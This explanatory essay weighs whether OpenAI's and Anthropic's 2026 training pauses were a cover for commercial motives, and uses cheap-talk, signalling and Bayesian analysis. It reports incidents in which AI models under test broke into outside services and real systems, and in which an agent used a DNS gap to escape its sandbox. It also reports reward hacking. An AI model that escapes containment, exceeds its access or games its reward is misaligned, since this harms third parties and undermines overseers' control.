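# Whether AI labs' safety pauses on training in 2026 were a cover for commercial retrenchment

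## What did the labs pause, and what did they ask others to do?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models, stopped or postponed parts of that training several times and gave safety as the reason. In the same months, the heads of four competing companies spoke in favor of slowing the whole industry. These companies, known as frontier labs, had spent the previous years racing to release stronger models. Critics soon argued that the reasons were commercial, and that the labs were short of money or computing capacity, had stopped making progress, or wanted to hold back their competitors. Which explanation fits depends partly on what stopped, because "pauses training" could mean halting anything from a few categories of risky exercise to the whole first stage of training a new model.

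### How a frontier model is made

A language model like the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude goes through several stages before customers use it. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. Engineers track its average prediction error, called the loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), treats loss as a measure of how well a raw model, one that has only been pretrained, can compress the information in text. A raw model can continue a document plausibly but makes a poor assistant.

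In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Kaplan explains that this is when models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Each task has an "environment", made up of instructions, files, tools and a scoring rule. Many environments let the model run code, so the labs enclose them in a sandbox, an isolated computer system that should offer no route to the outside. A well-known weakness of the method is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its trainers never intended. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, gives cheating on an assessment as an example. Most of the 2026 pauses applied to reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising because models act on their surroundings at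 this stage, rather than only reading as they do in pretraining.

Staff and outside evaluators test the model during and after training. They measure what it can do, including hacking, and how closely its behaviour matches what its makers want, which the field calls alignment. The lab then releases the model and serves it, which means running the finished system to answer customers. Running a model for any purpose is called inference, and much of it happens inside the lab. Staff use unreleased models for their own work, and reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model repeatedly to see what it does.

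Every stage needs compute, meaning time on specialised chips. Chip time used to pretrain the next model is unavailable for serving customers or for reinforcement learning on the current one. Safety work also needs these chips. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the inference it monitors. A pause in training is therefore also a decision about how to use the chips, which is why it can be interpreted as a commercial move.

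Labs save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so they can stop a run and later resume from any of them. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model named Mythos Preview, which had begun to show signs of reward hacking, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This episode attracted far less attention than the steps that followed it.

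| Start (2026) | Lab | What stopped or waited | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Models under test had broken into Hugging Face |
| July or August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Safer training environments and more evidence of alignment had to come first |
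| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security rules; Astra's release | Varied by job; OpenAI judged Astra fit for release on 1 September | Astra might be capable of severe cyberattacks |
| About August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments; hacking tests of unreleased models | Several weeks; some environments still off on 31 August | Claude models had entered real systems during tests |
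| 25 September (announced) | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its newest models | About four weeks | A model had reached the internet from its sandbox |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | A higher standard of security and alignment; no incident |

### OpenAI in July and August

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company, along with four services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI first responded by briefly stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed restricted code execution again fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one, clearing some and sending others back for changes.

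The two-week halt that made the headlines was narrower, covering reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI disclosed it in a post on 18 August, after it had ended. The company wrote that it used the time to harden its research environments, attack them to find weak points, and extend its monitoring to more of the work. The post doesn't say when the halt took place, but OpenAI's later post, *Path to Astra* (2026), places it after the Hugging Face incident, and the Associated Press dates it to July.

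OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run waited longer. It was still on hold on 18 August, while staff ran smaller training jobs and tested how the models behaved, and it went ahead on 28 August. It is unclear whether the run was interrupted or started late. In August OpenAI described it as "planned", which suggests that it had not begun, but on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had paused earlier. The September post also mentions holding back larger runs for future versions of Astra, so a late start seems more likely. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at that point.

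None of these announcements mentions a halt to pretraining. Smaller-scale training and evaluation carried on throughout August.

OpenAI restricted Astra, then its next major model, for a separate reason, as Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stricter safeguards. The top level for hacking is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Earlier OpenAI models had been one level lower, at "High". On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)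 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

The pause attached a condition to each job, so it had no single end date. On 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move into more secure computing environments, with safety and alignment work due to move first. OpenAI also delayed the model's release. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that the safeguards were now good enough for release. Only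 a small group of testers would get the model's advanced hacking abilities at first.

OpenAI was slowing down that August both because of something its models had done and because of what a different model, Astra, might be able to do. The two slowdowns overlapped, since the two-week halt included some of Astra's training.

### Anthropic's partial halt

The day after OpenAI disclosed its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a similar pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also been pausing things, and said it had made the changes in the preceding month.

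Two sets of events prompted the pauses. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards for a hacking test, got into real computer systems because an outside contractor's test environment had an open internet connection. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. Anthropic wrote that it then suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It also switched off the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning was running again by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand or install better monitoring.

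Anthropic's step was smaller than OpenAI's in one respect, because it removed certain kinds of exercise from training and its account does not describe stopping an entire run. The company told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), which also says of both companies that "neither is stopping."

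The same Anthropic post describes an earlier and in some ways larger interruption. In April the company froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Its teams had been building environments faster than reviewers could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic avoids because it fears this could teach a model to hide its thoughts. During the freeze, staff flagged faults in more than a tenth of the environments in use and put those environments back only after repairing them. That spring Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The freeze applied to changes in the training material, so it was not a training pause. It does show that Anthropic slowed its own work before the summer's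 incidents and the public campaign for a slowdown, though the company published this account after both.

### The September halt at OpenAI

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had again paused training of its newest models. Reports differ on what prompted the pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, Associated Press, 2026) notes that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of summer incidents in which its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. This timing alone does not show that the incidents prompted the pause. Two other reports attribute it to a more recent event. One of them, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026), says that a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited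 access to the internet.

*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business daily 北京商报, gives the fullest description of that event. On 20 September an agent working on an information-retrieval task in a training sandbox tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found that the sandbox did not properly filter DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within fifteen minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI rated the event less severe than earlier ones.

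The halt covered training, evaluation and any inference in which the newest models used tools. It applied only to internal development, so ChatGPT and the paid interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models ran as normal. OpenAI also decided not to resume the run in which the escape had happened, but to begin a new one that included more alignment training. This set that run back further than stopping and restarting from a checkpoint would have.

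OpenAI did not set a fixed length for the pause when it announced it. It told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again in future. It disclosed the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The two announcements are 28 days apart, so the pause lasted about four weeks, though it could have been a few days shorter or longer because work may have stopped at any point after 20 September and resumed some time before 23 October. The scope of the pause is also unclear. 北京商报 writes of "training" without qualification, whereas KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* lists only reinforcement learning and internal use of the top models as the activities that resumed, so pretraining may well have continued throughout.

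### Anthropic postpones its next model

The step Anthropic disclosed on 30 November was the only one that year that plainly concerned pretraining. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had decided that it needed better alignment and security than it had at the time before training its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It planned to spend the time mainly on alignment and on protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision, and that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

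Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic will extend the delay if the work is not satisfactory by January. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also announced that Anthropic would, on a trial basis, wait 14 days after finishing any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. This rule, described by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, restricts what Anthropic does with a new model but does not restrict its training.

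### Four acts under one word

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the relevant passage of the essay on the forum LessWrong the same day. The title makes a common but slight mistake, because Anthropic had nothing running that it could have paused. People debating the labs' motives tend to use "pause" for four different acts, which differ in what they cost and in how far an outsider can check them.

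Stopping a run interrupts training that is already under way. The chips must be reassigned or sit idle, and many employees know that the run has stopped. OpenAI's halts in July and September were of this kind, as was Anthropic's in August, though it applied to only part of the training material.

A postponement moves a run's planned start to a later date. Anthropic's delay was a postponement, and OpenAI's hold on its largest reinforcement learning run probably was too. Outsiders can measure a postponement only against the original plan, which is private. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the announcement alone whether the November date was firm, or whether the chips, data and staff would have been ready.

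Withholding a finished or nearly finished model delays sales but need not delay research, because the lab can still use the model internally and train its successor. In August, OpenAI both delayed Astra's release and restricted its internal use. News reports easily merge these two measures because they began together. Releasing a model to selected partners first, as both companies have done, is a milder form of withholding.

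When someone at an AI lab calls on everyone to slow down, the call by itself changes nothing at that lab. If governments or rivals respond, it slows competitors too.

Evidence about one of these acts is often of little use in judging another. The training halt never extended to customers, so ChatGPT's uninterrupted service in September does not show that the halt was a sham. A lab can also hold back a finished model without training any less.

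### The calls for a general slowdown

The labs' public appeals began before the pauses. On 4 June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development, and promised research into how a credible slowdown could work. OpenAI had published a different view the day before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that democratic governments must set the rules, not "private companies acting alone".

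The two positions moved closer over the summer. In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to Nolan. She also reports that some people in the industry saw the summer's training pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the companies cited the security incidents, and OpenAI's post of 18 August does not mention the letter.

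The labs have since come to prefer the word "pacing", which is looser than "pause". Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which would need rules that bind competitors and that outsiders can verify. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, drew a similar distinction when he told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a welcome first step but ad hoc.

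Amodei published the first of his two essays on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that the labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He proposed outside evaluators inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an understanding with states such as China. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The November essay added an outline for legislation and made the point more strongly, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The training delay he reported in the same essay is compatible with that position, because it postponed only one company's run, by some weeks.

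Three rivals backed the September essay within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026): Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who owns the lab xAI. Trent, a blogger and sharp critic of Anthropic, considers their agreement suspicious. Press coverage supports his account of Altman, since Condon also lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who had called for a slowdown. By November the chief scientists were discussing specifics. Pachocki proposed that each lab adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, and on 4 December Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve.

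Hassabis and Musk endorsed a slowdown but did not announce one of their own. At the start of September, Nolan described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a training pause, after OpenAI, and later coverage of the September halt and the November delay adds no third lab. That coverage does not report that Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese lab DeepSeek stopped a run, postponed one or held back a finished model on safety grounds, although Axios reported in August that every major lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents. Another lab could still have paused something without the public hearing of it, since OpenAI revealed its two-week halt only after it had ended, and Anthropic revealed its August measures when most of the training was already running again.

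## What is the accusation, and how could it be tested?

The suspicion of a commercial motive appeared in print the day after OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Cynics, he wrote, would say that the labs were trying to keep competitors from catching up, wanted to rein in spending before selling shares to the public, or were "simply out of compute capacity". Siegler did not adopt any of these explanations, and allowed that the labs might just dislike what they were seeing in their newest models and fear losing control of them.

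Most of the accusations came a month later, after Amodei's essay of 12 September and the endorsements from his rivals. The bluntest is by the journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols in *Computerworld*. Tangermann (2026), in *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, quotes him as suggesting that the big American companies may hope a slowdown will mean lesser domestic rivals "can't catch up", and that it could also help OpenAI "save cash on R&D". Tangermann adds that AI executives are nowhere near proving that their spending on data centres will pay off.

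EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, reprinted from The Conversation (a site where academics write for general readers), has the fullest list of motives. The headline gives two possibilities, "a safety pause" and "a strategic retreat". According to the article, a slowdown could delay strict laws, such as the ban on superintelligent AI that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. It could also let overstretched labs earn back what they spent on their existing models. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. Good training data is also getting harder to find, so a coordinated pause could be "a convenient public reason for a plateau in AI model performance". However, the article acknowledges that the summer's hacks may have forced the companies to act.

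The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026) makes a different charge in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*. He argues that anyone who repeats a story about how dangerous the labs' products are helps the labs raise investment capital. This accusation of hype fits poorly with the idea that the labs were hiding cutbacks, because danger stories would raise money whether or not anyone stopped training. Doctorow also considers the Hugging Face break-in, the incident behind OpenAI's July halt, much less remarkable than it sounded. He says a simple program kept asking a chatbot what to try next, and the chatbot drew its suggestions from years of published transcripts of hacking contests. But he calls this a very reckless way to run such software. If he is right, OpenAI had a good reason to stop and fix its test environments, however unimpressive the chatbot was.

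The Japanese edition of Will Douglas Heaven's MIT Technology Review article, *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ*, is similarly ambiguous. The headline calls it unnatural that sworn enemies should all demand a slowdown together, and Heaven recalls that Musk and Altman had been attacking each other's reputations in court only months before. According to the introduction, the hacking incidents point to a faulty, badly trained model rather than one that was too clever. The introduction leaves open whether the labs are rushing to reduce risk or to fix their own urgent problems. The second motive is self-interested, but it would mean the pause was for repairs, which is roughly what OpenAI said.

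All these critics wrote between 19 August and 22 September, so they could not have known about OpenAI's second halt or Anthropic's postponed pretraining. Most of them were thinking of the calls for a general slowdown. A motive that explains why Altman endorsed an essay in September may not explain why OpenAI switched off reinforcement learning in July.

### What each motive predicts

We can test an alleged motive only if we would expect it to produce something that a sincere safety pause would not. The critics' suggestions amount to six motives, which would lead us to expect quite different things.

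| Alleged motive | Who raised it | What to expect if it decided a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Saving cash | Vaughan-Nichols, EconoTimes, Siegler's cynics | Total spending on chips and research falls, and the lab cuts its most expensive training first |
| Scarce compute | Siegler's cynics | The freed chips go to paying customers, and training resumes when new capacity arrives, whatever the state of the safety work |
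| Hiding a plateau | EconoTimes | Models were already improving more slowly, and the lab keeps its measurements of progress private |
| Blocking rivals | Vaughan-Nichols, EconoTimes, Siegler's cynics | The lab campaigns for rules that bind others and avoids slowing down alone |
| Forestalling laws | EconoTimes | Announcements cluster around votes and hearings, and the lab offers voluntary steps in place of binding rules |
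| Promoting a share sale | Doctorow (for raising capital in general) | Announcements dwell on the model's power and come shortly before the offering, while little training stops |

Some of these pull against each other. A lab that is short of compute has more demand than its chips can meet and would like more of them, whereas a lab that is short of cash would like to pay for fewer. Both might pause training, but they would do different things with the chips afterwards. (Whether a pause saves any cash depends on how the lab pays for its chips.)

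Critics mention blocking rivals more than any other motive, but it explains a pause least well, because a lab that stops training by itself gives its competitors time to catch up. It explains the appeals for everyone to slow down much better. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported for NPR on critics who said that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate those companies' power just as many others were trying to catch up. If this argument is persuasive, it counts against the September essay and its endorsements, but critics still need a different argument against the halts.

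The alleged plateau is in principle the easiest motive for outsiders to check, because progress can be measured. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, which a lab hiding a plateau probably wouldn't do, although a lab might also wait to publish until its numbers looked good. The motive of forestalling laws seems to fit Anthropic badly, since Amodei's November essay asked for legislation. It fits better if the aim was to get a mild law instead of a harsh one like Sanders's.

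Going public could give a lab a reason to pause training or a reason to continue. Siegler's cynics imagine a company cutting its costs before investors look at the accounts, and Doctorow imagines one advertising how frighteningly powerful its product is. But investors might also value a company less if its next model is late. Hornstein wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that it was unclear how the two companies' pledges to slow down would affect their public offerings.

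Two days before Amodei's essay, Shultz (2026) made the opposite accusation in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, describing Altman as desperate to show what his models can do before the money runs out. If that is right, financial trouble makes a lab speed up. It is hard to make both accusations about the same pause. If the labs only talked about slowing down while training continued as before, they may have been insincere, but they had no retrenchment to cover up.

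### Three claims in one

The cover claim has three parts: the lab had an undisclosed commercial reason to pause, that reason decided the pause, and the lab cited safety to hide it. Evidence for one part does little to support the others.

1. A commercial reason existed: the lab stood to gain something from stopping. Accounts, figures on chip capacity and the state of the market can show this.
2. The commercial reason decided the matter: without it, the lab would have carried on training. This takes evidence about the decision itself, such as its timing and scope, the options that managers considered, or what similar labs did without the same commercial reason.
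3. The lab gave the safety reason to conceal the commercial one: the people who approved the announcement knew why the lab was really stopping and chose to say something else. Internal messages or a witness could show this, and so could proof that the safety story was false.

The critics have mostly shown that a commercial reason existed. EconoTimes describes how leading companies "may benefit" from a slowdown, and Vaughan-Nichols describes what they "may hope". Both points are reasonable, but a large company benefits in some way from nearly everything it does, so anyone looking for a benefit afterwards will usually find one. The accusation also requires evidence that the benefit tipped the decision and that somebody lied about it.

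Doctorow and Heaven come closer to the question of concealment because they examine the safety story itself. It would be strong evidence of a cover if the Hugging Face break-in had been invented, but neither suggests that it was. They dispute how to interpret the event and how impressive it was, and a lab can be sincerely alarmed by something an outside expert finds banal.

A lab may also have had both safety and commercial reasons for a pause and published only the safety reason, which is more flattering. Mixed motives like these are probably the most common kind in business. The announcement would be incomplete, and investors or regulators might object to the omission, but it would not be a cover in the sense defined here as long as the safety reason alone would have been enough for the lab to pause.

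Whether a pause was wise depends on how large the risk was, what the lab did with the time and what was lost by delaying, not on why the lab paused. A factory that shuts down a dangerous machine when orders are weak protects its workers as much as if it had done so in a busy month. A pause can also be sincere and still be useless. The motive still matters because it helps predict what the lab will do next. A lab that stopped because it was short of chips will probably not stop again when it has plenty, even if the danger is greater by then. Governments deciding how far to rely on voluntary restraint need to know whether it will last once it becomes expensive.

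### Would the lab have paused anyway?

The usual way to test whether a reason decided something is to ask what would have happened without it. For the cover claim, the question is whether the lab would still have paused if pausing had brought it no commercial benefit. In that hypothetical, the lab would have had the same security incident or worrying test results, but also cash and chips to spare, good progress on its models and no share sale coming up. If it would have kept training, the commercial reason made the difference.

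This counterfactual test works well when a lab had a single reason to pause, but not when it had two that were each sufficient. In the standard example, two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it at the same moment. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so the test absurdly implies that neither burned it down. A lab can be in the same position if the safety problem and the chip shortage were each serious enough to stop training. It would have paused without the shortage, and also without the safety incident, so both sides of the public argument can claim to have been proved right.

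It helps to ask about each reason separately, because there are four possible combinations.

| Was safety enough alone? | Was the commercial reason enough alone? | What it means for the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Safety decided it; any commercial gain was a side effect |
| Yes | Yes | Either reason would have done; removing one changes nothing |
| No | Yes | The commercial reason decided it; the cover claim is true if the lab also hid this |
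| No | No | The lab needed both reasons together |

The last row is easy to overlook. A safety team might have wanted to rebuild the sandboxes for months but not had time until a gap opened in the training schedule. The lab would not have paused for safety alone, or just to save money. Critics and defenders would each be partly right, and an announcement that mentioned only safety would be misleading but not fabricated.

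Outsiders can't observe what the labs would have done in 2026 with more money, but they can, for example, compare labs that had similar incidents and different finances. Google and Meta have large profitable businesses outside AI, and neither is known to have stopped training after that summer's cyber incidents. This mildly supports the cover claim, because it suggests that a security incident does not by itself make a lab stop. The support is limited because the incidents were not equal, as OpenAI's models had broken into another company.

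Another test is whether the pause matched the problem. If the lab stopped the activities that had gone wrong, left the rest running, and resumed once it had made repairs, the safety reason explains the details of the pause as well as the fact that it happened. A commercial reason would tend to produce a different pattern, because a lab trying to save money has no particular reason to stop cheap, risky jobs or to keep expensive, safe ones running.

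Pauses that nobody outside the lab knew about at the time can also help test the accusation. Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments in April, and the public learned of it months later. A secret freeze can't do much for a company's image or share price, although it could still save chips.

### Whose reason was it?

The discussion so far has treated "the lab" as one person with one set of motives. A frontier lab employs thousands of people, and several of them must agree to stop training. They may agree for different reasons.

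Doctorow (2026) takes up the point in a second post, *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, written five days after the first. He is responding to the computer scientist Cal Newport, who rejects the theory that warnings of AI catastrophe are a marketing pitch or a way to win friendly regulation. Newport thinks the leaders of the labs sincerely believe what they say, and he points to a long record of words and actions that fit the belief. Doctorow accepts that sincere believers exist, but argues that they share their boardrooms with cynics who spread the same warnings to sell the product and raise the share price. He writes that each group thinks it is using the other, and that both are partly right.

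Doctorow is hostile to both groups and offers no evidence about any particular decision. But his picture of a divided boardroom seems more realistic than a company with a single secret plan, and it makes the cover claim harder to state. For example, the head of research might ask for a halt because of a break-in, and the finance chief, who could block it, might allow it because chips are short. Both approvals are necessary. The company then has no "real reason" beyond these two reasons, and the employee who writes the announcement may know only one of them. To show concealment, a critic would have to name someone who knew the commercial reason was decisive and who helped prepare the statement.

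In their July letter, lab employees did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. So the letter is poor evidence that the workforce demanded one, or that the signers were hypocrites for continuing to train models.

Courts and historians judge motive by identifying who had the power to decide and reading what those people wrote at the time. Outsiders have almost no such records for the 2026 pauses, so they have to rely on the public statements the companies chose to make and on visible actions that required the companies to give something up.

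### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied how informative a statement is when the speaker has an interest in being believed. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) is the standard treatment of cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send and that the listener can't verify. In the best-known version of its model, an expert knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here the number can represent how dangerous AI models are. The expert sends a message to a listener, such as a government, which then chooses how strictly to regulate. The government wants the strictness to match the danger. The expert wants it to exceed the danger by a fixed amount *b*, perhaps because rules would burden competitors more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the strictness chosen and the strictness it wanted.

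If *b* is zero, the expert can report the number and the government can believe it. If *b* is above zero, the expert has a reason to exaggerate and the government knows it, so precise reports stop being credible, though rough categories can still be. With *b* at 0.1, the most informative outcome has only two messages, "low" and "high". The expert uses "high" for everything above 0.3, so the government learns much less from "high" than from "low". Once *b* reaches a quarter, even two categories are no longer credible, and the government learns nothing from the expert.

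The September endorsements look a lot like talk without action. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the labs' new stance as putting safety ahead of growth "even at a cost", but endorsing an essay does not stop any chips from running. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had already raised this objection to the July letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes his remark as one of three common criticisms, along with the worry that China would not wait and the suspicion that incumbents wanted rules to keep newcomers out.

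Sinofsky's objection is weaker than it sounds, because someone can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, just as a person can favour higher taxes without voluntarily paying more. The letter came close to making this point when it acknowledged that no company or country would slow down unilaterally. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, also thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. So if a lab calls for a slowdown but keeps training, that is little evidence either way about whether it is sincere.

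Actions can carry more information than words if they cost less for people who have the quality being signaled than for people who don't. In the simplest example in Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones a half. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get the schooling if 2 − *y* is less than 1, so *y* has to be above 1. More productive workers will get it if 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1, so *y* has to be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the two groups correctly, even though the schooling in the example teaches nobody anything.

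Schooling works as a signal here because it is harder for the people who would be faking. If it were equally hard for everyone, it couldn't separate them. Critics and defenders of the labs both tend to miss this when they argue about whether the pauses were "costly". A pause would be a good signal of concern about safety if a worried lab would accept the loss and an unworried one would not. An unworried lab with spare cash, spare chips and a promising run under way would lose a lot by pausing. But an unworried lab that had little use for the training that month could stop, lose almost nothing and collect praise for it. The lab with the strongest commercial reason to pause is also the one that loses least by pausing. How strongly a pause is evidence of sincerity therefore depends on how much the lab was giving up.

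The timing of OpenAI's August announcement suggests that the company was giving something up. Axios noted that it came days after Anthropic had insisted it had no need to slow down, so OpenAI risked falling behind on release dates while both companies were preparing to sell shares. OpenAI's decision in September to restart a run from the beginning is harder to explain as a mere show of caution than a simple halt would be, because it discarded work that had already used chips. The pledges may also have hurt business, if Hornstein is right that they unsettled some startup customers. But that would have affected Anthropic and OpenAI whether or not they meant the pledges, so it is weak evidence of sincerity.

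A statement can also be more credible if someone else can check it. If a company blames a pause on a break-in at another company, the victim can contradict it. Nobody outside Anthropic is similarly placed to contradict Amodei's explanation for the November delay, which was that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule combines evidence of different strengths. It starts with the odds between two hypotheses and, for each piece of evidence, multiplies them by how much more likely that evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The numbers below are invented to show how the method works.

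An outsider might start with even odds on whether a lab that paused training would have done so on safety grounds alone. The outsider might then learn three things: the lab was under financial pressure, it had recently suffered a documented security incident, and it moved compute from training to serving customers during the pause.

| Evidence | Probability if the lab would not have paused on safety grounds alone | Probability if it would have | Ratio | Odds so far |
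|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 1 |
| Financial pressure | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 1.125 to 1 |
| Recent documented incident | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.42 to 1 |
| Compute moved to customers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.84 to 1 |

Odds of 0.84 to 1 equal a probability of 0.84 / 1.84, or about 46%. After all three pieces of evidence, the outsider is slightly less suspicious than at the start.

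Financial pressure moved the odds least, although critics talk about it most. Taken alone, it raises the probability only from 50% to 53%, because frontier labs are under financial pressure nearly all the time. If 80% of sincere labs would also be short of money, learning that this lab is short of money hardly distinguishes it from them. Even conclusive proof of the pressure would not change this. Critics would do better to look for evidence that is common among labs with a hidden reason and rare among the others. If Shultz is right that a lab running out of cash hurries to show off its models, the ratio for financial pressure could even fall below 1.

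A triggering incident is the strongest evidence in a lab's favour, and OpenAI's July halt clearly had one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He gave this reason more than two weeks before the company's own post on the pause, and before most of the critics had written anything.

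Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, and they may well not be. A lab under financial pressure is more likely to move chips to paying customers whatever its reason for pausing, so the first and third rows of the table partly count the same fact twice. Suppose that, among labs under financial pressure, the probabilities of moving compute are 0.65 and 0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.3. The ratio then drops from 2 to 1.3, and the final probability from 46% to 35%. The pause itself also makes moving compute more likely, because it frees the chips that were training a model, and a sensible manager will find another use for them even if the pause was entirely about safety.

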